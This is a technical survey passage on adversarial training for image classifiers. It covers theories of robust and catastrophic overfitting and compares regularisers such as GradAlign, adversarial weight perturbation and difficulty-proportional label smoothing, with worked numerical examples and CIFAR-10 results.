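Suppose an input has four coordinates. The first is the signal, which is 10 for class +1 and −10 for class −1. The other three are noise, each +1 or −1 at random. The attacker can change only the signal, by up to 9.8, so a full attack shrinks it to 0.2 for class +1 and −0.2 for class −1.

There are three training points. If we multiply each point's noise by its label, we get (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1). By chance, each noise coordinate agrees with the label for two of the three points.

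A linear classifier scores a point by multiplying its coordinates by weights and adding the results. If the length of the weight vector is fixed, the attacked training points score highest for their correct class when the weights are in the proportion 0.6 : 1 : 1 : 1. Each point then scores 0.6 × 0.2 + 1 = 1.12. A weight vector of the same length that used only the signal would give a score of 0.37.

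On a new point, the noise contributes 3, 1, −1 or −3 to the correct class, with probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Without an attack, the signal contributes 6, so the classifier is always right. But under attack the signal contributes only 0.12, so the noise determines the prediction and the classifier is right half the time. Robust accuracy is 100% on the training points and 50% on new ones, while clean accuracy is 100% on both. The signal-only classifier is always right, even under attack.

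This result depends on how much of the signal the attack can remove. With a limit of 8 instead of 9.8, the attacked signal would be 2 and the best weights would be 6 : 1 : 1 : 1. Every attacked new point would then score at least 12 − 3 = 9.

### Clean generalisation with robust overfitting

*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2025) proves a similar result for a small neural network whose inputs are each divided into patches. One patch is $\alpha y w^*$, where $w^*$ is a fixed signal direction of length 1, $\alpha$ is the signal's strength and $y$ is the label, +1 or −1. The other patches contain Gaussian noise at right angles to $w^*$.

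The network has two layers, and each neuron raises its response to an odd power $q$. Two numbers then determine its score. If $w_r$ is the weight vector of neuron $r$ and $X_i[j]$ is noise patch $j$ of training example $i$, they are

$$U=\sum_r\langle w_r,w^*\rangle^q,\qquad V_i=\sum_r\sum_j\langle w_r,\,y_iX_i[j]\rangle^q$$

$U$ measures the network's alignment with the signal, and $V_i$ its alignment with the noise in example $i$. The score for the correct class is proportional to $\alpha^qU+V_i$. The attack can move the signal patch along $w^*$ by up to $\varepsilon$ but cannot change the noise, so it can change the score to $(\alpha-\varepsilon)^qU+V_i$.

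The training loss combines clean and attacked images, and the network goes through three phases:

1. The signal alignment grows fastest, mainly because the signal is strong in the clean images.
2. The network classifies clean images well, so they have little further effect on the weights. The attacked images still have a high loss, but they contain almost no signal, so the signal alignment nearly stops growing.
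3. The attacked images keep changing the weights through their noise patches, until $V_i$ is large enough to classify each training example under attack.

At the end of training, $U$ is of order $\alpha^{-q}$ and every $V_i$ is of constant order. The signal therefore contributes a constant amount to the score of a clean image. An attack multiplies this contribution by $((\alpha-\varepsilon)/\alpha)^q$. Li and Li choose the radius so that the attack leaves about $1/\sqrt d$ of the signal, up to a logarithmic factor, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in a patch. Ignoring that factor, with $d=100$ and $q=3$ the attack leaves a tenth of the signal and a thousandth of its contribution. They prove that the clean test error and robust training error approach zero as $d$ grows, while the robust test error is at least about one half.

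They also simulated this with 20 training points, $\alpha=10$ and noise of about the same length as the signal. The network classified every training point correctly, with and without an attack. On new points, it reached 98.5% clean accuracy but only 17.5% robust accuracy. This is below the roughly 50% expected from guessing from the noise alone, so the PGD attack in the test could probably change the noise patches too. The simulation's radius was also 10, which is enough to erase the signal and slightly more than the theorem allows.

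Li and Li start with an ordinary classifier that is accurate but not robust. They change its prediction to the correct label throughout the allowed region around each training image and leave it unchanged elsewhere. The new classifier has perfect robust accuracy on the training set. It needs roughly $ND$ extra parameters for $N$ images with $D$ coordinates each, whereas a truly robust classifier needs a number of parameters exponential in $D$ for some data distributions.

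For CIFAR-10, $ND$ is about 154 million. A WideResNet-34-10, a common large network in this field, has about 46 million weights, yet it reached 99.57% robust training accuracy in Li and Li's experiments. Real networks can evidently fit the regions around their training images with fewer than $ND$ weights. The exponential requirement is a worst case, so it doesn't show that networks for photographs must be that large.

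The training attack in the theorem is exact, so it has no generation noise. The four-coordinate example suggests that an unfinished search could help in this setting. If the training attack stops after 8 units, short of the 9.8 limit, training gives weights of 6:1:1:1. Under the full attack, the signal then contributes 1.2, which outweighs noise of −1 but not −3, so robust test accuracy rises from 50% to 87.5%. The gain comes entirely from the smaller perturbation, without any randomness, and may not carry over to real networks.

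### Feature purification

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) reaches a much more favourable conclusion about adversarial training. Yuanzhi Li also co-wrote both Li and Li papers discussed here, and the conclusions differ because the assumptions do. In the *Feature Purification* model, each input combines a few features (about $k$) from a large dictionary of $d$ features, plus noise. The label depends on a weighted sum of the features present in the input.

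They prove that ordinary training gives many neurons weights of roughly this form:

$$w\approx \underbrace{M_j}_{\text{one feature}}+\underbrace{\frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\ne j}w^*_{j'}M_{j'}}_{\text{dense mixture}}$$

Here $M_j$ is a dictionary feature and $w^*_{j'}$ is the weight of feature $j'$ in the label. The dense mixture contains a small amount of every other feature. It builds up because its direction correlates with the label on average, and gradient descent picks up such correlations even when they don't improve the final accuracy.

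With $d=10{,}000$, $k=25$ and all label weights equal to 1, the mixture has a coefficient of 0.0025 on each feature and a length of about 0.25. A typical input has 25 features of size 0.2 with random signs, so its length is 1 and it changes the mixture's response by only about 0.0025. A perturbation of length 0.1 spread evenly over all the features changes the response by 0.025, which is ten times as much, even though the perturbation is a tenth as long as the input. Since many neurons contain similar mixtures, the same perturbation affects them all.

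Adversarial training removes these mixtures and leaves most of each feature intact. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarially training a network already trained on clean data produces near-perfect robust accuracy while changing the weights by only a vanishing fraction of their total size. In their model, ordinary training learns the mixtures even with unlimited data, so overfitting does not explain the original network's vulnerability to adversarial examples.

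Their main guarantee covers any training attack that meets a smoothness condition, including randomised attacks, but it ensures robustness only against that same attack. If the attack is poor, the network may not need to remove all of the dense mixture. For the single-step fast gradient method, they prove robustness against every perturbation within the radius. Single-step training can therefore succeed completely on suitable data, even though it has collapsed on photographs.

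### When adversarial training favours robust features

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, start from random weights instead. They assume that every class has a strong robust feature that appears in few patches and a weak non-robust feature that appears in many.

Their simulation shows why ordinary and adversarial training differ. Each input had one robust patch of strength 2 and 15 non-robust patches of strength 1. Early in ordinary training, a feature's growth depends on the sum of the cubes of its patch strengths, which is 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one, so the non-robust feature grows faster at first. An attack of radius 1.2 can cancel a non-robust patch but only reduces the robust patch to a strength of 0.8. Once the attack reaches full strength, the sum is still $0.8^3\approx0.51$ for the robust feature but close to zero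 for the non-robust one.

The attack takes one step along the raw gradient and then clips the result. The weights start out small, which makes the gradient small and the first perturbations weak. The network therefore learns non-robust features until the attack is strong enough to cancel them. In the simulation, robust accuracy stayed at zero until about epoch 150 and then rose. A sign-based attack would have produced full-size perturbations from the start, so this early phase might look different in standard adversarial training.

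Li and Li's theorem states that the network eventually learns the robust features and generalises well under attack. The attack in the theorem starts at the clean image and only approximates the worst perturbation, because the exact one has no simple formula. The approximation does no harm in this model. Li and Li leave multi-step attacks to future work.

The most important difference between the 2024 model and the 2025 theorem is how much signal remains after an attack. In the 2024 model, the robust features are much larger than the attack radius. Allen-Zhu and Li likewise keep the radius below the size of the smallest features that appear in an input. In the 2025 model, the attack removes nearly all of the signal and can't change the noise. The 2025 network also grows in proportion to the number of training examples, which makes memorisation easier, while the 2024 network is much narrower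 relative to its data.

Both situations might occur in the same dataset. People still recognise most CIFAR-10 images after a perturbation of 8/255, so the attack usually leaves plenty of signal. But in Lee and colleagues' experiments, networks could resist attacks on the hardest images only after training on them. The 2025 theorem may describe the hardest images better, while the 2024 theorem describes the easier ones.

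### Linearly separable perturbations

The noise in the 2025 theorem comes from the image, but a perturbation can also contain its own pattern. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proves that single-step perturbations are linearly separable by the labels of their images.

They take a two-layer network $f(x)=a^\top\sigma(Wx)$ with random weights, where $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Its input gradient is $W^\top D_xa$, where the diagonal matrix $D_x$ has a 1 for every neuron that is active on $x$ and a 0 for the others. If all the neurons were active, the gradient would be $W^\top a$ for every input. About half are active on a typical input, so the gradient always points partly in this common direction. In a simplified version with random activity, the overlap $a^\top WW^\top D_xa$ has mean ½ and variance

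$$\frac{5}{4m}+\frac1d+\frac{2}{md}$$

for $m$ neurons and $d$ input coordinates. With $m=1{,}000$ and $d=3{,}072$ the standard deviation is about 0.04, so the mean is more than 12 standard deviations above zero.

The attack lowers the scores of class +1 images and raises the scores of class −1 images, so it moves the two classes in roughly opposite directions. A linear classifier with weights $-W^\top a$ can therefore predict the label from the perturbation alone. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it does so correctly for every example. They extend the result to very wide networks whose weights stay close to their starting values during training.

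In practice, the perturbations often remained linearly separable after training. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier fitted perturbations from a ResNet-18 almost perfectly throughout ordinary training at a low learning rate, and it also worked on perturbations of test images. At a higher learning rate, the perturbations became harder to separate but were still easier to separate than the images. Increasing the attack from 5 to 100 steps made little difference. Perturbations from an adversarially trained network were easier to separate than those from an ordinary one.

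Zhang and colleagues infer that networks may fit these perturbations during adversarial training instead of learning the true features, which could reduce clean accuracy. They do not test this explanation, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

During training, a network receives the sum of each image and its perturbation. The paper shows that these sums are also linearly separable if the input has far more coordinates than there are images. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates and the training set has 50,000 images, so the result doesn't apply to it, although a deep network might still find the pattern.

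Tian's experiment with saved perturbations partially tests whether a new network can easily predict the label from the perturbation. A network trained and tested on images perturbed against an untrained network made more errors than one trained and tested on clean images. If this prediction were easy, it should have made almost none. Tian used a multi-step attack, which the theorem doesn't cover, but the result suggests that networks don't automatically use a pattern in the perturbations that predicts the label.

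Separability alone also doesn't explain why single-step training can collapse while multi-step PGD training usually doesn't, because the perturbations are easy to separate in both cases. An easy pattern may be necessary for a network to learn a shortcut, but it isn't sufficient.

### Useful features in perturbations

A shortcut that exists only in perturbations would be useless on clean images. Ilyas and colleagues, in their 2019 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found that some perturbations contain features that are useful there. Their experiment had four steps:

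1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a target class for each training image and perturb the image slightly until the classifier predicts that class.
3. Relabel the perturbed image with the target class, although to a person it still looks like the original class.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on clean images with their correct labels.

With random targets on CIFAR-10, the new network reached 63.3% clean test accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. In another version, every image of one class received the same new label, so the visible object was consistently paired with the wrong label. The new network still reached 43.7%, so the perturbations must have contained features that also occur in ordinary photographs, and the network must have learned them.

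This is compatible with the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, because the two results concern different networks. The gradient of a random network reflects its random weights, so the common pattern in its perturbations is unrelated to what cats or dogs look like. The gradient of a trained network reflects what the network has learned about the images.

In adversarial training, an attack may add dog features to a cat image, but the label is still "cat". The added features contradict the label, whereas in the relabelling experiment they agreed with it. Training should therefore discourage the network from relying on them, as in the 2024 model.

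### When attack and training keep reversing each other

Ilyas and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both made their perturbations against a fixed network. But in adversarial training, any shortcut the network learns changes the next attack. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) analyses this interaction for a linear classifier, as a game in which an attacker and a defender take turns. The attacker picks the worst perturbation for the current weights, then the defender finds the best weights for the perturbed data.

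For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation is $-y\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which is the same for every input of a class. Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if the size of its class mean is at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose a feature has a mean of 1 for class +1 and −1 for class −1, and $\varepsilon = 3$. If its weight is positive, the attack moves these means to −2 and 2, so the feature now indicates the wrong class. The defender responds with a negative or zero weight. If the weight is negative, the next attack moves the means to 4 and −4, and the defender's best weight is positive or zero again.

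They prove that this reversal happens for every non-robust feature. They also construct data with one robust feature and many non-robust ones, on which the weights never converge. However, the theorem's lower bound on the non-robust features' share of the total squared weight can be tiny. For example, the theorem's conditions hold with 10,000 non-robust features of mean 0.1 and variance 1, a radius of 0.25, a weight penalty of 8 and a robust feature that matches the label 65% of the time, but the bound is then only about 0.05%. The actual share may be much larger.

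The game does have a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone. At the equilibrium, the defender's classifier gives every non-robust feature a weight of zero. The attacker moves each such feature's class means exactly to zero rather than past it, so the defender has no reason to use the feature. In the example above, the attacker shifts the means by 1, although it could shift them by 3. Balcan and colleagues prove that the classifier has the same weights at every equilibrium.

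Ordinary adversarial training is less prone to these reversals because it updates the weights only slightly after each attack. Suppose the weight in the example and the learning rate are both 0.01. If every training example still has a positive loss and we ignore the weight penalty, the weight's next values are −0.01, 0.03 and 0.01, and then the cycle repeats. The weight never settles, but it stays close to zero, and a lower learning rate would keep it closer. Substituting the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss and minimising that directly also gives a robust classifier. The failure in the theorem therefore comes from fitting the weights fully to perturbations computed for earlier weights.

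A random start would not prevent the reversals. With a step of $1.25\varepsilon$ and clipping, the average shift is about $0.86\varepsilon$, as in the earlier one-coordinate example. This shift still reverses any feature whose mean is below $0.86\varepsilon$, including those in the non-convergence theorem, whose means are below $0.5\varepsilon$. The reversals depend on the average shift, and varying the perturbations around that average has little effect on them.

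### Spurious attributes and inconsistent perturbations

"Spurious feature" can also mean an attribute that often accompanies the correct class, such as a water background behind a waterbird. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, study this case in a linear model. They train one classifier on clean data, perturb the data against it, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data.

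With moderately biased data, ℓ∞ perturbations could reduce the classifier's reliance on the spurious attribute. Suppose the true feature has a mean of 1 in a class, while the background has a mean of 1 when it matches the label and −1 when it doesn't. If the background matches in 75% of images, its mean across the class is 0.5. A perturbation that reduces both means by 0.3 leaves 0.7 for the true feature and 0.2 for the background, so the background loses a larger share of its value. If the background is much easier to distinguish and nearly always matches the label, the perturbation can instead increase the classifier's reliance on it. Wang and colleagues also ran standard adversarial training on synthetic data and found similar behaviour. Their result concerns patterns that many images share, so it doesn't explain how a network memorises the noise in one image.

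Perturbations can also regularise training by accident. Donhauser and colleagues examined this in *Interpolation Can Hurt Robust Generalization Even When There Is No Noise* (2021). They call a perturbation inconsistent if it changes the true class of an input. Suppose the true class depends on whether one coordinate is positive. An attack of radius 1 can move a training point from 0.5 to −0.5 on that coordinate, but training keeps the original label.

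If enough points cross the true boundary, a linear classifier can't fit them all, and its weights stay moderate instead of growing towards an exact fit. This can help because fitting every training point can reduce robust accuracy even when all the original labels are correct, as Donhauser and colleagues show. The inconsistent perturbations then act like a penalty on large weights.

Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the same kind of mismatch. Its effect may depend on what the model can fit. Mismatched labels can stop a limited model from fitting its training data exactly, but a large network can memorise them, as the random-label experiments showed. Any accidental benefit would therefore probably be smaller in a large network. Neither that benefit nor the label noise that Dong and colleagues describe depends on generation noise.

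### Random starts and unfinished searches in the theories

The next table shows which attacks the main theories cover.

| Theory | Attack | Random start | Unfinished search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Li, 2025 | Exact, along the signal | No | No |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Any that meets a smoothness condition | Allowed | Allowed |
| Li and Li, 2024 | One clipped gradient step | No | Yes, one step only |
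| Zhang and colleagues | One gradient step on a fixed network | No | Yes, one step only |
| Balcan and colleagues | Exact for a linear classifier | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Exact for a fixed linear classifier | No | No |

Only Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem allows for a random start, but its guarantee is the same with or without one, so it can't predict whether a random start improves generalisation. None of the theories that include a one-step attack compares it with a multi-step attack on the same data. A direct test of the noise's effect could use Li and Li's 2025 model, keep the average size of the perturbations fixed, and vary only how much they differ between random seeds.

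## Tests of regularisers that target the noise or its effects

No published study seems to measure generation noise and penalise it directly during training. The evidence on regularisers therefore comes from penalties on things the noise might cause or worsen, such as erratic gradients near an image, abnormal adversarial examples or memorised labels.

A direct penalty would be easy to write down. We could run the training attack twice on the same image and weights with different random seeds, which gives two perturbations $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, and add this term to the loss:

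$$\lambda\,\|p(x+\delta_1)-p(x+\delta_2)\|_2^2$$

Here $p$ is the list of predicted class probabilities and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing $\delta_2$ by continuing the first search for many more steps would instead target the unfinished search. Even the first version would double the computation needed for the attack.

If penalising differences between the network's outputs on two runs of the attack improved results, the reason would still be unclear, because the penalty also makes the network's output smoother in general. A control to test this would apply the same penalty to two points that are equally far apart but don't come from two runs of the attack. If that helped as much, the gain would come from smoothing.

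The closest existing work changes the random start rather than penalising its effects. *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing* interprets the random start as randomised smoothing, which smooths a function by averaging it over random nearby inputs, and uses this idea to propose a different start. It reports about the same robustness as TRADES in roughly a third of the time. Jia and colleagues also replace the random start, using a learned one. *RegMix* (2025) adds regularisers, but it doesn't isolate generation noise either, because it combines mutual learning, a technique from knowledge distillation, with training on several objectives at once.

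### GradAlign

Because FGSM is exact only where the loss gradient is constant, Andriushchenko and Flammarion penalise changes in the gradient's direction. Their regulariser, GradAlign, compares the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random point nearby:

$$\Omega=\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y),\,\nabla_xL(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Each coordinate of $\eta$ is uniform on $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$, and training minimises the FGSM loss plus $\lambda\Omega$. Suppose the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) at the clean image and (0.4, 0.3) at the noisy one. The cosine is 0.52, so the penalty is 0.48. Making both gradients ten times smaller wouldn't change this, so a network can't lower the penalty just by shrinking its gradients.

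GradAlign uses the random draw only as a probe. Its attack is plain FGSM, so the training perturbation keeps its full length and has no randomness. The method changes the network, rather than the attack, so that a single step works.

In the FGSM run that collapsed around epoch 23, the average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. Before that, the single-step search was nearly as good as PGD at increasing the loss, which was never more than 5% higher under PGD than under FGSM.

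Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a small network with one convolutional layer of four 3×3 filters. They trained it with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 10/255, and it collapsed around epoch 6. One filter had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, which detects edges by comparing a pixel with its neighbours.

A standard Laplace filter multiplies the centre pixel by −4 and adds its four nearest neighbours. Its output on a flat patch is zero, but uniform noise of ±10 per pixel gives that output a standard deviation of about 26. A filter that averages the nine pixels returns the patch's brightness, and the same noise gives its output a standard deviation of only about 2. The Laplace filter's output on a smooth patch therefore depends mostly on the noise.

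In the small network, this filter was inactive at most positions in a clean image, but noise activated it at nearly half of them. Each activation changes the gradient. Setting the filter to zero raised the average cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers couldn't find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks, so they turned to a penalty on the gradient itself.

They also prove that a very wide network of this kind starts training with an average cosine of at least 0.5. A ResNet-18 started at 0.85, which helps explain why FGSM training works at first.

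The main test was the comparison across radii described earlier, which used five seeds and no early stopping. FGSM with GradAlign did not collapse at any radius on CIFAR-10, or even at 24/255 and 32/255 in a further test. It matched the clean accuracy of 10-step PGD training and came closer to its robustness. GradAlign also prevented the collapse of 2-step PGD training at 16/255.

These results have two qualifications. The first is that Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose the penalty's strength on the test sets. On CIFAR-10 they settled on $\lambda=0.2$ at 8/255 and $\lambda=2$ at 16/255, and interpolated for the other radii:

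$$\lambda=0.2\times10^{(\varepsilon-8)/8}$$

with $\varepsilon$ in units of 1/255. On SVHN, the value at 8/255 was 2.5, more than twelve times as large. Tuning on test data probably flatters the scores slightly, but it is unlikely to account for the difference between a collapsed network and a stable one.

The other qualification is that training with GradAlign takes about three times as long as with FGSM, because the weight update has to differentiate through the gradient in the penalty. FGSM needs two forward and backward passes per batch and $K$-step PGD needs $K+1$, so by that count GradAlign takes about as long as 5-step PGD. That would be the fair comparison, but the experiments compare GradAlign with 2-step and 10-step PGD. N-FGSM also avoided collapse up to 16/255, and it takes no longer than FGSM.

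GradAlign's benefit seems to come from preventing collapse. It made little difference where FGSM training was already stable, at small radii on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255. It also did not prevent robust overfitting. In longer runs of up to 200 epochs, training never collapsed, but robust test accuracy became slightly worse. The benefit cannot come from removing random-start noise, because the FGSM attack has no random start.

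However, the GradAlign penalty also keeps FGSM close to the best perturbation, so it reduces the error from the unfinished search as well as smoothing the network. To separate these effects, one could add GradAlign to 10-step PGD training at a radius where that training is stable. The longer search leaves less error to remove, so a large gain would suggest that smoothing was responsible.

### GAT and NuAT

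Guided adversarial training (GAT) and nuclear-norm adversarial training (NuAT), both by Sriramanan and colleagues, compare the network's predictions instead of its gradients. GAT trains on the clean image and penalises the change in prediction under a single-step attack:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|p(x+\delta)-p(x)\|_2^2$$

NuAT puts the changes in predictions for a batch into a matrix, one row per image, and penalises its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. If two images' predictions both change by a distance $a$ in the same direction, the norm is $\sqrt2\,a$. If the two changes are at right angles, it is $2a$. NuAT therefore penalises varied changes more heavily than uniform ones.

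Used alone, GAT reached 50.98% robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255 but only 1.25% at 16/255, possibly because its penalty depends only on the two ends of the attack step. For example, moving an image $a$ units along the attack direction might change its loss by $0.1a-0.0125a^2$. The change is zero at 8 units, where the step ends, so the prediction there may be the same as on the clean image. But the loss peaks at 4 units, where a multi-step attack could stop. GradAlign would be more likely to detect this problem, because the gradients of a collapsed network also change under random noise.

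Adding GAT or NuAT to N-FGSM instead tests whether the penalty helps beyond the noise. N-FGSM alone already avoids collapse at 16/255, so the noise would be enough to explain why a combined method stayed stable. To show a benefit from the penalty, the combined method would have to outperform N-FGSM alone under the same attack and training schedule.

### The abnormal-example penalty

In *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, Lin, Yu and Liu (2024) penalise abnormal adversarial examples, whose loss falls during the attack step. In the epoch when their random-start run at 16/255 collapsed, these examples were 19 times as common as before, and in the next epoch they were about 66 times as common. During the collapse, robust accuracy fell to nearly zero in 18 weight updates, while the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70.

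Leaving abnormal examples out of training, which was tried first, delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Training on them therefore seems to speed up the collapse without being its only cause. A penalty goes further because it discourages the network from producing them.

For a batch of $m$ images, $n$ of them abnormal, the penalty is

$$\lambda_1\frac{n}{m}\Big(\lambda_2A+\lambda_3\max(B_{\text{abnormal}}-B_{\text{normal}},\,0)\Big)$$

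$A$ is the average amount by which the attack step lowers the loss on the abnormal examples. $B$ is the average squared change the step makes to the network's raw class scores, calculated separately for abnormal and normal examples. Suppose 4 of 100 images are abnormal, their loss falls by 0.3 on average, and $B$ is 5 for the abnormal images and 2 for the normal ones. With every $\lambda$ equal to 1, the penalty is $0.04\times(0.3+(5-2))=0.132$.

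Because of the maximum in the formula, the penalty doesn't push the abnormal examples' scores to change less than the normal examples' scores. The fraction $n/m$ has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change the count. It only strengthens the other two terms as more abnormal examples appear.

In a 7-step PGD test, the penalty prevented the collapse at 16/255. Lin and colleagues report that it also works at other radii and on other datasets and networks. The method needs no additional attack or backward pass, and they describe its overhead as negligible, which would be a clear advantage over GradAlign.

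Since the penalty is zero in any batch without abnormal examples, its main effect is probably to prevent collapse. The attack keeps its random start and its single step, so the penalty doesn't remove the noise from the attack itself. The result doesn't show that abnormal examples need special treatment, because penalising large changes in the scores also smooths the network. A useful control would apply the second term to an equal number of randomly chosen normal examples. If that also prevented the collapse, general smoothing would be enough.

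One could also reverse the penalty, so that it rewards abnormal examples. If this made a stable run collapse, that would be stronger evidence that abnormal examples help to cause the collapse. Zhao and colleagues did the same with activation differences, and found that penalising them prevented the collapse while rewarding them induced it.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

The penalties so far concern what happens when the image changes. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) concerns what happens when the weights change. Wu and colleagues introduced it in 2020, in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, for multi-step training:

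$$\min_\theta\;\max_v\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta+v,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

Here $v$ is a change to the weights. In each layer, its length can be at most a small fraction of the length of that layer's weights. In practice, each update has four steps:

1. Run PGD on the images as usual.
2. Move the weights a short distance in the direction that most raises the loss on the perturbed images.
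3. Compute the weight gradient at this worse position.
4. Return to the original weights and apply the gradient there.

AWP favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. Suppose two sets of weights both have zero loss, but a weight change of size $v$ raises the loss to $50v^2$ for one and $2v^2$ for the other. Ordinary training doesn't favour either, since both losses are zero. With a weight change of 0.1, the losses become 0.5 and 0.02, so AWP favours the second.

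The paper found that the flatness of the loss correlated strongly with the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. Early stopping and TRADES, among other methods, flattened the loss without being designed to do so. This evidence is only correlational, but adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) changes the flatness directly.

Hameed and Buesser's runs with temporal ensembling, described earlier, include a matched test of small adversarial changes to the weights. On CIFAR-10, these changes raised final accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.5 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2 points. On SVHN, they raised final accuracy under AutoAttack by about 10 points and also improved clean accuracy.

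These were multi-step runs, so the gains probably come from reducing robust overfitting rather than preventing a sudden collapse. They don't depend on less noisy perturbations either, because AWP keeps the same kind of image attack, including any random start and stopping rule. AWP might make the network less sensitive to the attack's errors, but it would also make it less sensitive to many other things.

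It is less clear whether the weight changes in adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) have to be adversarial. Random noise in the weights raised robust test accuracy by 1.5 points in Xing and colleagues' standard training, though on a different set-up. Comparing AWP's changes with random ones of the same length, under the same training conditions, would settle this.

### Layer-wise weight perturbation

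Lin applies weight perturbation to single-step training, adapting the size of the perturbation to each layer. The aim is to break up the pseudo-robust shortcuts described above, which form sooner in the early layers. Lin reports that the method disrupts them effectively.

If the choice of layers matters, this method should do better than a perturbation of the same total length spread evenly through the network. If both work equally well, the benefit comes from flatter weights in general and is little evidence of where the shortcut is.

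Its success is also hard to reconcile with Pan's drift account. Pan found that the training loss was almost the same at the averaged, robust weights as at the collapsed ones, so there is little reason to expect a perturbation chosen to raise that loss to point towards the collapse. The method may work indirectly, by changing the path the weights take, or the loss may be less flat than Pan's measurements suggest.

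### Averaged teachers and less certain predictions

Other methods are meant to stop the network from becoming too confident about its training images. *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* (2022) uses a teacher, a second copy of the network whose weights are a running average of the trained network's weights. From a chosen epoch onwards, a consistency penalty pulls the network's prediction on the perturbed image towards the teacher's prediction on the clean one.

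The training attack changes at the same epoch. PGD still starts from a uniform random point, but it now maximises the usual loss plus the disagreement with the teacher. Any gain could therefore come from the averaged targets or from the different perturbations. Training with the same penalty but the original PGD attack would separate these two effects.

In *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023) deliberately change the perturbations. They define adversarial certainty as the variance of the network's raw scores across the classes on a perturbed image. For example, scores of (4, 0, 0) have a variance of 3.56, compared with 0.67 for scores of (2, 1, 0). Their method first updates the weights to lower this variance, then generates new adversarial examples against the updated weights and trains on those.

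Lower certainty isn't by itself evidence of robustness, because halving every score divides the variance by four without changing any predicted label. Halving the scores can also change how well cross-entropy PGD works, as Croce and Hein showed. One could test whether the new perturbations matter by keeping the step that lowers the variance but training on adversarial examples generated before that step.

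NoiLIn, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), gives random wrong labels to some of the training images in every epoch, and raises the share of mislabelled images once robust overfitting begins. The wrong labels change every epoch, so the network can't memorise them as it can memorise a fixed wrong label. This remedy is therefore compatible with the idea that mismatched labels cause robust overfitting.

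If one label in ten is wrong, and the wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other nine classes, the average loss on a fixed set of perturbed images equals the loss under label smoothing with 90% probability on the correct class and about 1.1% on each of the others. NoiLIn adds random variation around that average.

A wrong label can also misdirect the attack. If a cat image is labelled "dog", an attack that raises the loss on "dog" makes the image look less like a dog, and perhaps more like a cat. Training then uses a weaker perturbation than it would with the correct label. To isolate the effect of the labels, the attack should use the correct labels and only the weight update should use the wrong ones. Comparing the result with ordinary label smoothing at the same average strength would then show whether the randomness adds anything.

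### Difficulty-proportional label smoothing

The strength of label smoothing can vary between images. Lee and colleagues found that removing the hardest training images improved robustness, but the gain began to shrink once they removed more than about 20% of the training images. The best share to remove depended on the radius. When they instead kept the hard images and smoothed their labels, robustness improved by a similar amount, with a smaller loss of clean accuracy. Smoothing the labels of the easier images lowered robustness.

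They therefore propose difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS). For the first 90 epochs, training proceeds as usual while the program records how often the network misclassifies each clean image. It rescales these records to a difficulty $s_i$ between 0 for the easiest image and 1 for the hardest. From then on, the correct class of image $i$ has a target probability of

$$\lambda_i=1-(1-\lambda)\,s_i$$

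and the other classes share the rest equally. If $\lambda=0.6$ and $s_i=0.5$, the correct class gets 0.8 and each of the other nine gets about 0.022. The easiest image keeps its ordinary label.

A theorem supports this choice by showing that, in a simplified linear model, the best $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the strength of the robust feature in the image. Taken literally, this result would give an image with no robust feature a target of zero for its correct class, below the 10% that represents complete uncertainty among ten classes. The theorem therefore supports stronger smoothing for harder images, but not the exact formula.

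Lee and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 networks with PGD at 8/255. Their experiments include an unusually good control, which gives every image the same amount of smoothing, equal to the average under DPLS. The next table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and robust accuracy under adaptive auto attack on four datasets, all in per cent. STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten classes.

| Treatment | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, robust | SVHN, robust | STL-10, robust |
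|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 | 27.36 | 35.20 | 33.12 |
| Remove the hardest 10% | 86.44 | 52.56 | 28.05 | 40.87 | 33.15 |
| Uniform smoothing | 86.96 | 51.99 | 27.67 | 38.44 | 32.05 |
| DPLS | 87.13 | 54.03 | 29.33 | 42.01 | 34.75 |

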